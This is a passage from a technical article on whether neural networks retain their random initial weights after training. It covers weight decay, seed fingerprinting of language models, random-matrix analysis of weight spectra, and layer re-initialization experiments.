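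The formula for W_T shows how. Old updates decay at the same rate as W0, so the weights are a weighted sum of roughly the last 1/(λη) updates, here about 67,000. Suppose each update to a weight contains an independent random part with standard deviation s, for example from the choice of batch. The variance v that this noise adds to the weight settles where decay removes as much as each step adds:

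$$v = (1-\lambda\eta)^2 v + \eta^2 s^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v \approx \frac{\eta s^2}{2\lambda}.$$

Adam rescales gradients, so s would be about 1 if they were pure noise. With the numbers above, v would then be 0.00075, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.027. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, a typical starting weight is 1/64, or 0.016. Training noise alone could therefore put more random content into the matrix than it had at the start.

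Real updates are partly signal, so s should be smaller. If s is 0.1, then after 100,000 steps the training noise in a typical weight has a standard deviation of about 0.0027, compared with 0.0035 for the leftover initialization. The two would look much alike, and nobody could separate them without knowing W0.

W0 can also influence the network long after its own values have decayed. In the earlier example, a unit starts out slightly sensitive to vertical edges. Once later layers rely on that sensitivity, gradients keep renewing it against the decay. After a million steps, the unit's weights come from recent updates, but W0 is still the reason this unit detects vertical edges rather than the unit beside it. The decay calculation therefore measures how much of W0 remains in the weights, but not how much the trained network depends on W0.

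### Memory of the starting scale

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested that dependence by looking at accuracy. They drew the starting weights of image classifiers with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sigma_w}{\sqrt{\text{number of inputs}}}$$

and varied σ_w from 0.1 to 2.5 in 25 steps, keeping everything else in the training procedure the same. If networks with different starting scales end up equally accurate on new images, the procedure has forgotten the scale. The paper's measure of "initialization memory" is the gap between the best and worst scale, after averaging accuracy over ten random seeds at each. (A seed is a number that fixes the output of the random number generator, so the same seed gives the same starting weights.)

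In the main experiment, Das and colleagues trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer network with 6.6 million parameters, on 40,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. They combined the 25 scales with five batch sizes and five optimizers: plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), SGD with momentum, Adam, AdamW, and Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices. They ran each combination with ten seeds, producing 6,250 trained networks. The learning rate always started at 0.001 and declined over 300 passes through the data. For each run, they report results from the snapshot with the lowest loss on a separate validation set.

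This learning rate is deliberately very low for plain SGD. At a batch size of 128, SGD fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale, but its accuracy on new images fell from 85.0% at σ_w = 0.1 to 58.6% at σ_w = 2.5, a spread of 26.5 points before rounding. The spread was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon. Momentum barely helped SGD at this batch size, but at a batch size of 16 it cut the spread from 22.8 points to 10.9.

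More training did not help SGD either. After 5,000 passes at a constant learning rate, the spread was about as large as before, although this check used a single seed and five scales. Larger steps and an explicit penalty on the size of the weights (L2 regularization, which for plain SGD acts like weight decay) worked much better:

| Training procedure | Spread at batch size 16 | Spread at batch size 128 |
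|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 points | 26.5 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, penalty 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

Finally, Das and colleagues tried a well-tuned SGD recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay of 0.0005 and random distortions of the training images. At a batch size of 128, accuracy differed by 0.0 points between the two extreme scales, 0.1 and 2.5, and was the highest in the study at 94.2%. The comparison could miss a difference at scales in between, but it makes a large remaining effect unlikely.

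A network can fit its training data without forgetting its initial weights. At σ_w = 2.5 and batch size 128, Adam fitted the training images after about 15 passes, with a validation accuracy of 80%, which rose to 85% at its best snapshot about 40 passes later. SGD took 79 passes to fit the same images, and its validation accuracy stayed close to 59%.

Deeper networks had slightly smaller spreads under SGD at batch size 128 (24.2 points for ResNet-56 and 20.4 for ResNet-110), but not because they forgot their initialization better. At large starting scales, these networks increasingly failed to fit even the training images, and their accuracy was lower overall.

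### Why the scale matters so much to plain SGD

These networks use batch normalization, which rescales each unit's signal to a standard size. Multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights by a constant c therefore leaves its output unchanged, but it changes how fast the unit learns. The gradient becomes c times smaller while the weights are c times larger, so the relative effect of each SGD step shrinks by a factor of c². Raising σ_w from 0.1 to 2.5 makes c = 25, which shrinks that effect by a factor of 625. Adam rescales the gradient, so its relative steps shrink only by a factor of 25.

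Much of the 26.5-point spread may therefore come from different effective learning rates rather than from a bias in the random weights toward certain functions. Das and colleagues frame their question in terms of such a bias, which other researchers have proposed as the reason neural networks generalize. Their experiment shows that the training outcome depends on the starting scale, but it doesn't separate these two explanations.

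Batch normalization also explains why longer training didn't help. Since scaling a unit's weights has no effect on the loss, the gradient g is perpendicular to them, and a step changes their squared norm to

$$\|W-\eta g\|^2 = \|W\|^2 + \eta^2\|g\|^2 .$$

Plain SGD can only make these weights larger, so a layer that starts out too large stays too large unless something such as weight decay shrinks it.

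### Three clocks for forgetting

Das and colleagues propose that the number of passes through the data is the wrong unit for measuring forgetting. They use three sums over the training steps instead, which they call clocks:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{SGD}}=\frac{1}{b}\sum_t\eta_t^2,\qquad \mathcal{T}_{L_2}=\lambda\sum_t\eta_t,\qquad \mathcal{T}_{\text{adapt}}=\sum_t\eta_t .$$

The first applies to the noise and finite step size of SGD with batch size b. The second applies to weight decay or an L2 penalty and is the same sum that appears in the decay calculation. The third applies to adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

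They motivate the clocks with a network that has only two weights, a and b, where b is no longer the batch size. The network multiplies its input x by both weights, and its loss is (abx − y)². Only the product ab affects the output, so the imbalance D = a² − b² is a feature of the starting point that the data says nothing about. Write e for 2x(abx − y). A gradient step replaces a by a − ηeb and b by b − ηea, and a few lines of algebra give

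$$D_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta^2e^2)\,D .$$

In the limit of infinitely small steps, D never changes. With real steps it shrinks only in proportion to η², which is why the first clock adds up squared learning rates. Once the network fits its data exactly, e is zero and D stops shrinking, unless batch noise keeps producing errors. Weight decay shrinks both weights directly and reduces D in proportion to λη. Adam rescales the two gradients separately, so the terms that cancelled in the algebra no longer cancel, and D changes in proportion to η.

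This last part of the argument is weaker than it looks. If a and b are both positive and Adam moves them by exactly equal steps, D changes quickly but a − b stays the same, so the network still retains information about its start. The toy model shows why Adam can change the imbalance quickly, but the evidence that Adam erases this information comes from the experiments.

The first two clocks fit the SGD results fairly well. If we ignore the decline of the learning rate, low-rate SGD at batch size 128 reaches only 0.0007 on the first clock after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000, and the spread stays at about 26 points. At batch size 16 and a learning rate of 0.01, the first clock reaches 4.7 and the spread falls to 9.7 points. At batch size 128 and the same learning rate, the second clock reaches 0.94 with a penalty of 0.001, and the spread falls to 17.4 points. With a penalty of 0.005, it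 reaches 4.7 and the spread falls below one point. By the decay formula, 39% of W0 remains at the smaller penalty and 1% at the larger.

At every pass, Das and colleagues also estimated how strongly validation accuracy varied with the starting scale. When they plotted this sensitivity against the appropriate clock, the curves for different batch sizes roughly lined up. They present the clocks as an organizing principle, not as a theorem for networks like these.

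### Scale and individual entries

The measure of memory in these experiments averages over ten seeds at each scale. Each seed gives the network different starting weights, so averaging removes the effect of individual entries. A procedure could therefore score zero even if the finished weights still contained most of W0.

The AdamW runs probably come close to this. Their weight decay was 0.0001, and their learning rates sum to about 47 over roughly 94,000 steps at batch size 128. λΣη is therefore about 0.005, so decay alone would leave 99.5% of W0. The Adam runs had no weight decay, and their final weights depended just as little on the initialization scale.

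The two results are compatible, because the updates can be larger than W0 without removing it. In a layer where each unit has 2,304 inputs, the largest starting scale gives weights of about 0.05. If Adam's steps over the run were pure noise, they would add up to about 0.19 per weight. The final weights would still contain W0 at nearly its original size, but the changes added to it would be several times larger, so the starting scale would have little effect on the size of the final weights.

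### Recognizing a language model's seed

Tests for individual starting weights check for a trace of one seed that is absent from models with other seeds. Tong and colleagues presented one such test, SeedPrints, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes the test and explains why it works.

Transformers predict some tokens more often than others even before training. Li and colleagues gave untrained models 10,000 texts made of random tokens and recorded each model's most likely next token for each text. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, an even spread would give each token 0.002% of the predictions. A 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-2-style model predicted one token for 6.35% of the longest texts. With another seed, it predicted a different token for 10.2% of them. In a small LLaMA-style model, the most frequent token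 never exceeded 0.1%, so the strength of the effect varies greatly between architectures.

The preference for a particular token comes from the nonlinearity. Functions such as ReLU and GELU treat positive and negative inputs differently, so their outputs do not average to zero. Once multiplied by the next random matrix, this nonzero average shifts all the model's internal representations in the same direction, whatever the text. Attention then averages over the positions in a text, which cancels many of the differences between representations and leaves the shared shift. The random seed determines the direction of that shift and therefore the preferred token.

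Li and colleagues test whether two models share a seed as follows:

1. They feed the same random inputs to both models and record the final internal representation, a list of several hundred numbers per input.
2. For each model, they find the positions in this list with the highest average values, and keep the positions that are high in both models.
3. At each remaining position, they compute how strongly the two models' values rise and fall together across the inputs. This gives one correlation per position.
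4. They compare these correlations with those that the same procedure produces from two tables of independent random numbers. If the models' correlations are significantly higher, with a p-value below 0.01, they conclude that the models are related.

Researchers trained 12-layer LLaMA-style models from four seeds on about 10 billion tokens of web text, and their test matched every trained model to its own untrained version. The p-values from one of the two statistical tests they used ranged from 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 6 × 10⁻⁴.

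The most important control compared trained models with the starting weights of a different seed. All four models had seen the same text in the same order, so any similarity caused by the data would have appeared here too. The same statistical test gave p-values of 0.035, 0.385, 0.388 and 0.426, none of them significant. One value as low as 0.035 is not surprising among four unrelated pairs. Untrained models with different seeds also showed no relation.

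This control matters because shared data can make models look related. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared language models by how much their most likely next tokens overlapped on 250 factual prompts. The average overlap was 0.48 between Pythia models of different sizes, which share training data but no weights. It was only 0.39 between fine-tuned models and their base models, and 0.22 between unrelated pairs. After a correction for shared vocabulary, the first two figures fell to 0.35 and 0.33. Resemblance alone therefore does not show that one model inherited anything from another's weights.

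Li and colleagues also report successful matches after much longer training, up to 500 billion tokens for a model with seven billion parameters. Those tests compare Meta's Llama-2-7B, which was already fully trained, with models that Meta and others had trained further from it. These tests, and others with further training on children's stories and program code, show that trained weights leave a lasting trace, but not that random initial weights do. The evidence for traces of the random start itself goes up to about 10 billion tokens in small models.

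### How little a detectable trace may contain

The correlations behind these matches are small. Li and colleagues compared snapshots of one model during training with its untrained version. They used 10,000 random inputs and the 50 positions with the strongest initial preference. The correlations were systematically higher than those with a model from another seed, but the two distributions overlapped.

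With so many inputs, a test can detect very weak relations. Two unrelated lists of 10,000 numbers typically have an ordinary correlation of about 0.01, positive or negative. A correlation of 0.03 is therefore hard to attribute to chance, although it accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation. A test that combines many positions can detect even weaker effects. The p-value measures how confidently one can rule out chance, so it can be tiny even when the trace is weak.

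The seed also seems to have little effect on what a model writes. Suzuki and colleagues trained three of their billion-parameter models with different starting weights but the same text in the same order, and trained classifiers to tell which model had written a passage. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. A classifier that only counted word fragments was right 38.0% of the time, and a more capable one 39.9%. When the order of the training text also differed, accuracy rose to 44.5% and 46.1%. Much of what distinguishes these models therefore comes from randomness during training.

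A behavioural trace of the starting weights (W0) doesn't show where in the trained weights it is stored. The updates may have reinforced a preference that W0 created, in which case the trace could survive after W0 itself has decayed.

Comparing the weights directly would avoid that ambiguity about behaviour, but it would be an even more sensitive test. If a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix retained W0 at 0.1% of its original scale, with other content bringing the total norm back to its starting value, its entries would have a correlation of 0.001 with those of W0. Chance correlations between unrelated matrices of this size are typically about 0.00024, so the trace would stand out by four standard deviations while making up one millionth of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm.

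## Random-looking and structured parts of weight spectra

Researchers without a copy of W0 can still test the trained matrix by checking whether its singular values, which together form its spectrum, look like those of a random matrix. Much of the evidence that trained weights stay largely random comes from this comparison.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Take a matrix with n rows and m columns, where m is at most n, and draw its entries independently from a distribution with mean zero and variance σ². The singular values vary from one draw to the next, but in a large matrix their histogram hardly changes. Marchenko and Pastur derived its shape in 1967. If we write σ̃ for σ√n, the density of singular values ν is

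$$P(\nu)=\frac{n}{m}\,\frac{\sqrt{(\nu_+^2-\nu^2)(\nu^2-\nu_-^2)}}{\pi\,\tilde\sigma^2\,\nu},\qquad \nu_\pm=\tilde\sigma\left(1\pm\sqrt{m/n}\right),$$

between the edges ν₋ and ν₊, and zero outside them. The entries don't have to follow a bell curve. Uniform and Gaussian initializations with the same variance have the same spectrum.

For a square matrix with entry variance 1/n, the edges are 0 and 2, and the density simplifies to √(4 − ν²)/π, a quarter of a circle. Half of the singular values lie below 0.81, and some are close to 0, so the matrix shrinks vectors in some directions almost to zero. A matrix with 4,096 rows, 1,024 columns and entry variance 1/4096 has edges at 0.5 and 1.5, so it doesn't shrink vectors in any direction that much.

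In a trained matrix, the bulk is the part of the spectrum that fits this law, and outliers are singular values beyond its edges. The largest singular value of a finite random matrix fluctuates slightly around the upper edge, so *SETOL* (2025), a theory of learning based on weight spectra, counts a value as an outlier only if it exceeds the edge by more than the typical fluctuation.

### When a learned pattern stands out

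Suppose training adds one pattern to a random matrix:

$$W = W_{\text{noise}} + s\,u v^\top,$$

where u and v have length 1 and s is the strength of the pattern. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, use a 2012 theorem by Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi that gives the effect on the spectrum. For a large square matrix with noise variance 1/n, it reduces to

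$$\nu_{\max} \approx \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if } s \le 1,\\[2pt] s + 1/s & \text{if } s > 1.\end{cases}$$

A pattern of strength 2 produces a singular value of 2.5, above the bulk edge of 2. The update in the earlier 4,096-wide example had this strength, and it raised the Frobenius norm by only 0.05%. If the strength is 0.9, there is no outlier, and the largest singular value stays at 2, as it would without the pattern.

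The singular vectors of a visible outlier are also inexact. The squared cosine of the angle between the outlier's vector and the true u is 1 − 1/s². At s = 2 this is 0.75, an angle of 30 degrees. At s = 1.1, the outlier is at 2.009 and its vector is 65 degrees away from u, so a pattern recovered from it would be mostly noise.

A hidden pattern can still have a large effect. When the input is v, the noise contributes a vector of length about 1, and a pattern of strength 0.9 accounts for about 45% of the squared length of the output. A researcher who already knew u and v could find the pattern by computing uᵀWv, which would be about 0.9, whereas noise alone would typically give 1/√n, or 0.016 at width 4,096. The pattern doesn't stand out in the spectrum because the largest singular value is the maximum stretch over all directions, and noise alone stretches some directions by up to 2.

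For rectangular matrices, the threshold is σ̃(m/n)^(1/4). The theorem assumes that the noise entries are independent and that there are only a few patterns.

### Spectra with no clear bulk

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, modelled trained matrices as noise plus signal and sorted their spectra into five phases and one pathological case:

| Phase | Spectrum | Learned part in their model |
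|---|---|---|
| Random-like | Fits the Marchenko–Pastur law | Absent or too weak to see |
| Bleeding-out | Some values just beyond the edge | Medium-sized |
| Bulk plus spikes | A few values far beyond the edge | Large, in a few directions |
| Bulk-decay | Many values beyond a blurred edge | Correlations only partly captured by spikes |
| Heavy-tailed | No usable edge | Large and strongly correlated at every scale |
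| Rank-collapse | Many values at zero | Over-regularized |

They found bulk-plus-spikes spectra in LeNet5, a small, early image network. Nearly all the larger networks they examined, including the image network AlexNet, had heavy-tailed spectra, in which the singular values thin out gradually over a wide range and no cut-off separates signal from noise. In their model of these matrices, the random term is small, which contradicts the idea that a large trained matrix is mostly noise plus a few patterns.

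Changing only the batch size could move a network through the phases. Martin and Mahoney trained a miniature version of AlexNet with batch sizes from 500 images down to 2. As batches shrank, the spectra of its fully connected layers changed from random-like to heavy-tailed, and accuracy on new images improved. Nishikawa and colleagues later saw a similar effect in a digit classifier, where batches of 64 produced more outliers than batches of 256.

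A heavy-tailed spectrum is strong evidence that training has changed the matrix, because ordinary initializations don't produce one. It is weaker evidence of meaningful structure, because pure noise can also produce a heavy tail. Martin and Mahoney showed that the spectrum of AlexNet's last layer resembles that of a random matrix whose entries come independently from a Pareto distribution, which occasionally yields very large values. They use this random matrix as a model of strong correlations, but the resemblance doesn't establish that correlations cause the heavy tail in AlexNet.

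Martin and Mahoney also described the tails with power laws, which others have disputed. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, obtained practically the same exponents for AlexNet's three fully connected layers (2.29, 2.25 and 3.02). But they also tested whether a power law fits, and rejected it for six of eight spectra from four networks. Martin and Mahoney had mainly compared the power law with alternatives, and it could fit better than those and still fit badly. Thamm and colleagues agree that the distributions have heavy tails, so their objection concerns the exponent more than the missing edge.

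### Tests for randomness inside the bulk

Thamm and colleagues argue that most of a trained weight matrix is random and carries no information about the task. Their main example is a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, trained on CIFAR-10. The spectrum of its second hidden layer had a bulk close to the Marchenko–Pastur curve and some larger values. Because they had to adjust the curve to fit the trained matrix, they added tests that don't depend on the exact shape of the histogram.

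One of these looks at the gaps between neighbouring singular values. In a random matrix, the values repel each other and very small gaps are rare. After rescaling so that the average gap is 1, the gaps g should follow

$$P(g) = \frac{\pi g}{2}\,e^{-\pi g^2/4}.$$

Under this formula, 0.8% of gaps are smaller than 0.1, compared with 9.5% if the singular values were independent random points. Thamm and colleagues compared the formula with 22 trained layers from image networks of various sizes, up to AlexNet and VGG19, and could not reject it for any of them at the 5% level. They also counted the singular values in windows of different lengths, and the counts fluctuated about as little as random matrix theory predicts.

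The other main test checks whether the entries of singular vectors look random. In a random matrix, the m entries of a singular vector look like draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√m. Most singular vectors in the trained networks fit this distribution, but those with the largest singular values did not. Thamm and colleagues conclude that networks store what they learn in a few large singular values and their vectors, while the rest of the spectrum remains random from initialization.

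A good fit in the gap test reveals little about what a matrix contains, because the test's prediction holds for many kinds of random matrix. Thamm and colleagues chose the test because its prediction is universal in this sense.

A layer can pass every test for randomness even though training it improved the network's accuracy. They trained one network lazily by scaling up its output, and its second hidden layer passed all the tests, including the one for singular vectors. The network classified 50.4% of new images correctly. This fell to 42.3% when they reset just that layer to its starting weights.

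They attribute this to the update being so small that W0 hides it, much as noise hides a pattern of strength 0.9. When they subtracted W0 and analysed ΔW alone, they found a few large singular values with non-random vectors, as well as a large random-looking part. This random-looking part comes from training, although some of it may depend on W0.

### Wrong labels in random-looking directions

If the bulk is noise, removing it should not harm the network. In *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022) removed singular values from the weight matrices of image classifiers, starting with the smallest, by setting them to zero and multiplying the factors back together.

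In the first hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, the singular vectors looked random up to a singular value of about 2.3, close to the bulk edge of about 2. Of the singular values, 14.3% lay above that boundary. Accuracy on new images depended almost entirely on the largest singular values, in this type of network and in the much larger AlexNet and VGG19.

Staats and colleagues then shuffled some of the training labels, so that the network had to memorize wrong answers as well as learn the general rule. The wrong answers were mostly stored in intermediate singular values. In one convolutional layer trained on correct labels, the researchers could remove about 90% of the singular values before accuracy on the training images dropped sharply. With completely random labels, accuracy began to drop sharply when they had removed about 30%.

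The singular vectors of these intermediate values still passed the randomness test. The network had learned the wrong labels and used these vectors to reproduce them, so the vectors' random appearance did not show that they were left over from initialization.

This also made filtering useful. In networks trained with 40% of the labels shuffled, removing about 90% of the singular values in the hidden layers raised accuracy on new images by up to 2.5 points. Staats and colleagues increased the gain to as much as 6 points by also shrinking the remaining outliers to undo the shift that noise causes. In the square example above, this means moving a value of 2.5 back to 2. The combined method gained nothing in networks they had trained far beyond the point of fitting the data, where they think rule and noise had mixed throughout the spectrum, and it didn't improve VGG19 on new images.

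The result depends on where one draws the boundary, and drawing it requires an estimate of the noise level. Nishikawa and colleagues compared two ways to estimate it. The first matches the middle 60% of the singular values to the Marchenko–Pastur law, and the second fits the law to a smoothed histogram. In a layer with 512 singular values, the first method found 20 outliers and the second found 17 after training on MNIST digits. After training on CIFAR-10, they found 95 and 112. Compressing a small image network with either threshold gave 76.3% accuracy.

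Agreement between the methods doesn't show that the bulk is useless, because both assume that the matrix is signal plus independent noise. Nishikawa and colleagues deliberately chose networks that suit this assumption. Even so, when they removed the singular values inside the bulk of a digit classifier, its accuracy fell from 98.3% to 94.2%, more than tripling its errors.

### Small singular values in language models

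The case that the bulk is harmless is even weaker in transformers. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) studied three language models in *Small Singular Values Matter*: BERT, Llama-3.1-8B and a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. A transformer block has attention matrices (query, key, value and output) and a feedforward part, in which an up-projection matrix widens the internal representation and a down-projection matrix narrows it again. Query matrices had many outliers from the Marchenko–Pastur law, while attention-output matrices mostly stayed close to it.

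Some feedforward matrices had outlying singular values both above and below the bulk. To find out whether these mattered, Staats and colleagues compared each singular vector with the directions along which the layer's inputs vary. In one up-projection matrix of BERT, the vectors at both ends of the spectrum had an overlap above 0.5 with one of those directions, where 1 means they coincide. With 768 unrelated directions, the largest overlap would typically be only about 0.1. Vectors from the bulk overlapped much less than those at the ends.

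They then divided the singular values of Pythia's matrices into ten equal groups by size and removed one group at a time from all matrices of a given type. Removing the largest tenth always damaged the model's text predictions most. In the up- and down-projection matrices, however, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle.

A small singular value can matter if the inputs are large in its direction. For example, a direction with a singular value of 0.3 and a typical input of 10 contributes 3 to the output, while one with a singular value of 2 and a typical input of 1 contributes 2. The weight spectrum contains no information about the inputs. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the Marchenko–Pastur law to a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute, which do depend on the inputs.

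Staats and colleagues point out that the shape of the matrix also matters. A square random matrix already has singular values near zero, so training has little room to lower them. In a rectangular random matrix, the lower edge of the spectrum is above zero, so training can make a direction stand out by shrinking its singular value below that edge.

Findings on LASER (layer-selective rank reduction) seem to contradict these results. Sharma, Ash and Misra introduced the method in 2023 and reported that removing small singular values from language models improved performance. Earlier work by Hsu and colleagues had found small singular values essential. Staats and colleagues try to reconcile the two findings by noting that Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned their models before removing anything, whereas the LASER evaluation involved no further fine-tuning.

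They tested this on BERT with a set of yes-or-no questions. When they removed the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning, accuracy stayed within the normal variation between seeds, but it dropped sharply when they removed the same tenth after fine-tuning. They conclude that small singular values become important mainly through fine-tuning.

The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because fine-tuning after the removal may repair the damage. Their own results for Pythia also show that small singular values matter in a model that hasn't been fine-tuned. A simpler explanation for the different findings is that LASER changes selected layers, while Staats and colleagues changed every matrix of a type at once. Some layers may well contain small singular values that hurt performance, even if most do not.

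If removing part of a weight spectrum improves a network, that part was not necessarily random. In the image networks trained with shuffled labels, filtering helped because it removed wrong answers they had learned.

### Removing part of the bulk from larger models

In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) analysed the attention matrices of eleven transformers and ran removal experiments on four. In each run they removed either all the outliers or an equal number of randomly chosen bulk values. They measured the effect on three multiple-choice tests: HellaSwag (how a passage continues), MMLU (exam questions) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning).

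| Model and removed values | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, all outliers | 81.4% → 25.6% | 62.7% → 26.9% | 82.3% → 50.8% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, as many bulk values | 76.0% → 71.0% | 45.8% → 32.9% | 79.0% → 75.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, as many bulk values, value matrices only | 82.1% → 64.9% | 66.0% → 25.4% | 81.2% → 77.9% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |

In LLaMA-3-8B, the removal affected about 219 of the 1,024 singular values in each value matrix, and the model's score on exam questions fell to the level of guessing. Dewage and colleagues conclude that the bulk contains learned structure, especially for tasks that require knowledge. They tried only one random selection per setting, but a 40-point drop is unlikely to be due to an unlucky selection.

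Dewage and colleagues probably count too many outliers. They estimate the noise variance as the median squared singular value divided by 1 + γ, where γ is the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter side. With the standard formula for the edge, this estimate puts the cut-off for a square random matrix at about 1.14 instead of 2, so 31% of its singular values would count as outliers. In the query matrices of LLaMA-2-7B, they count an average of 1,519 outliers among 4,096 singular values, or 37%, and most of these could come from pure noise.

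Because the cut-off was too low, removing the "outliers" of Mistral-7B also removed part of its bulk, so the collapse can't be due to true outliers alone. But the low cut-off makes the bulk experiments more convincing, because every value below it lies well inside the true bulk.

Dewage and colleagues also report that value matrices have far fewer outliers in models where several attention heads share them, with 219 in LLaMA-3-8B compared with 1,392 in LLaMA-2-7B. Much of this sixfold difference arises because the shared matrices have only a quarter as many singular values.

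### Structure that looks random

A matrix can be entirely structured and still have the spectrum of a random matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries but only 4,096 singular values. The rest of its information is in its singular vectors, which can be rotated without changing the spectrum. For example, one can choose 4,096 perpendicular inputs, pair each with one of 4,096 perpendicular outputs, and give the pairs the singular values of a random matrix. The result is a lookup table that sends each input to its chosen output, yet no test of the spectrum's edges, gaps or counts can distinguish it from a random matrix.

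The test on singular vectors catches some such cases, but it uses only the distribution of a vector's entries. Shuffling the entries doesn't change the result, even though their order determines what the vector responds to. A singular vector made from the random-looking activations in Yang and Hu's infinite-width theory would pass the test.

Thamm and colleagues give a further example, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network that has the same architecture and random weights. If the student succeeds perfectly, all its weights may carry information about the task, yet they look exactly as random as the teacher's. Thamm and colleagues conclude that the approach depends on the data, and that it works for image classification because the rule to be learned fits into a low-rank matrix. More generally, a simple rule can generate numbers that pass any fixed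 set of statistical tests, which is the idea behind pseudorandomness.

Weights can also be truly random and still matter, as in the partly frozen classifiers of Rosenfeld and Tsotsos. In their study of transformers, Staats and colleagues also tested small image classifiers, freezing the first two layers at their starting values and training the rest. The network reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% when all layers were trainable. They then removed singular values from the first two layers of both networks until 80% of the total was gone. The fully trained network still reached 50%, but the partly frozen one fell to random guessing.

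Part of the difference comes from how the removal works. In a square random matrix, the remaining 20% of the total sits in only about a tenth of the directions, so the frozen layers, which had no outliers, lost most of what they passed on. In a trained layer, outliers make up much of the remainder and carry the signals that training has selected.

### Where a random bulk comes from

Even a bulk that really is noise may not come from W0. The earlier estimate for a decayed weight gave the leftover initialization a standard deviation of 0.0035 and the training noise one of 0.0027. If the two are independent, their variances add, for a total standard deviation of 0.0044. At width 4,096, the bulk ends at 2 × 0.0044 × √4,096, or about 0.57. A matrix with training noise of 0.0044 and no leftover initialization would have the same bulk. The Marchenko–Pastur law depends only on the total variance,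 so fitting it cannot show how much came from each source.

Training noise need not follow the law either. Each gradient step adds multiples of the layer's inputs to its weights, so random batches create more noise in directions where the inputs vary a lot. This could stretch the spectrum and even produce outliers that represent nothing useful.

If the bulk is much narrower than at initialization, weight decay has probably shrunk W0. Staats and colleagues fitted the law using each transformer matrix's own variance, because regularization had strongly changed some of the Llama matrices. They describe the attention-output matrices as close to their initial random state, but a fit with an adjusted variance shows only that the spectrum has the right shape, not that the initial weights are still present.

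The Pythia snapshots show that a matrix's spectrum can look random at the end of training even if the matrix acquired structure earlier. In the middle of the network, the attention-output matrix had begun to align with the layer's inputs after 1,000 training steps but later lost that alignment, and by the end its spectrum lay within the Marchenko–Pastur edges. A researcher with only the finished model might have assumed that training had barely changed this matrix.

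## What happens when starting values are restored or kept

Researchers can directly test whether a network needs the random-looking part of a weight matrix, something the matrix's spectrum can't show. They either restore a layer's starting values after training or keep those values fixed during training, and then measure how well the network works.

### Resetting one layer at a time

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, trained image classifiers and then reset single layers in two ways, without retraining afterwards. Re-initialization returns a layer to its own starting values, W0, saved before training. Re-randomization gives it new values from the same distribution. Both sets of values have the same statistics, but the other layers trained alongside a layer that started from W0.

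Their simplest network had three hidden layers of 256 units and classified MNIST digits. Re-randomizing any layer reduced the network's accuracy to the level of guessing. Re-initializing the first layer also reduced accuracy severely, but any one of the later layers could be returned to its own W0 with little loss. The network could therefore work without the training update to any one later layer, as long as that layer kept its original random values.

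The likely reason is that later layers had learned to use accidents of initialization, such as the earlier unit's slight initial sensitivity to vertical edges. Resetting that unit's layer to W0 preserves the sensitivity, so the next layer can still use it correctly. After a fresh draw, the unit responds to something unrelated, which the next layer's weights were not trained to use.

This suggests that one standard deviation can't replace all the noise in a matrix. In the later layers of this network, W0 alone works nearly as well as the trained matrix, even though it is entirely random. A description that kept only W0's statistics would lose the network's accuracy.

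Re-initialization removes the update ΔW and keeps W0, while re-randomization removes both, so neither exactly isolates the leftover initialization. A more direct test would replace W0 with fresh random numbers and keep ΔW. Re-randomization comes close to that test for layers that tolerate re-initialization, because their updates contribute little.

Zhang and colleagues call a layer "ambient" ("robust" in the 2022 journal version) if re-initializing it does little harm to the network's performance, and "critical" otherwise. Re-initializing layers above the first did less harm in wider networks. It did more harm on CIFAR-10 photographs than on digits, which suggests that harder tasks need learning in more layers.

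How far a layer moved during training did not reliably predict whether the network needed that layer's update. In the MNIST network, there was no obvious relation between movement and need. In VGG16, a larger image network, the layers that tolerated re-initialization had moved less on average per weight, and in ResNet-50 the relation was weak. In the lazy network of Thamm and colleagues, the second hidden layer had barely moved, yet resetting it lowered accuracy by eight points.

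The main experiments used neither weight decay nor batch normalization, so nothing steadily erased the starting weights, W0. When Zhang and colleagues added both, the layers still divided clearly into ambient and critical.

### Layers that tolerate any random values

Residual networks behaved differently. They consist of blocks, and most blocks add their result to their input:

$$y = x + F(x).$$

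If F(x) is small compared with x, the signal survives almost any change to the block's weights. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, residual blocks that tolerated re-initialization also tolerated re-randomization. The particular random values in these blocks hardly matter, so a purely statistical description of their weights might be enough.

A related experiment used a residual network with four stages of four blocks each, trained on CIFAR-10. For each prediction, one randomly chosen block in every stage was replaced with untrained random weights. Accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 88.2%.

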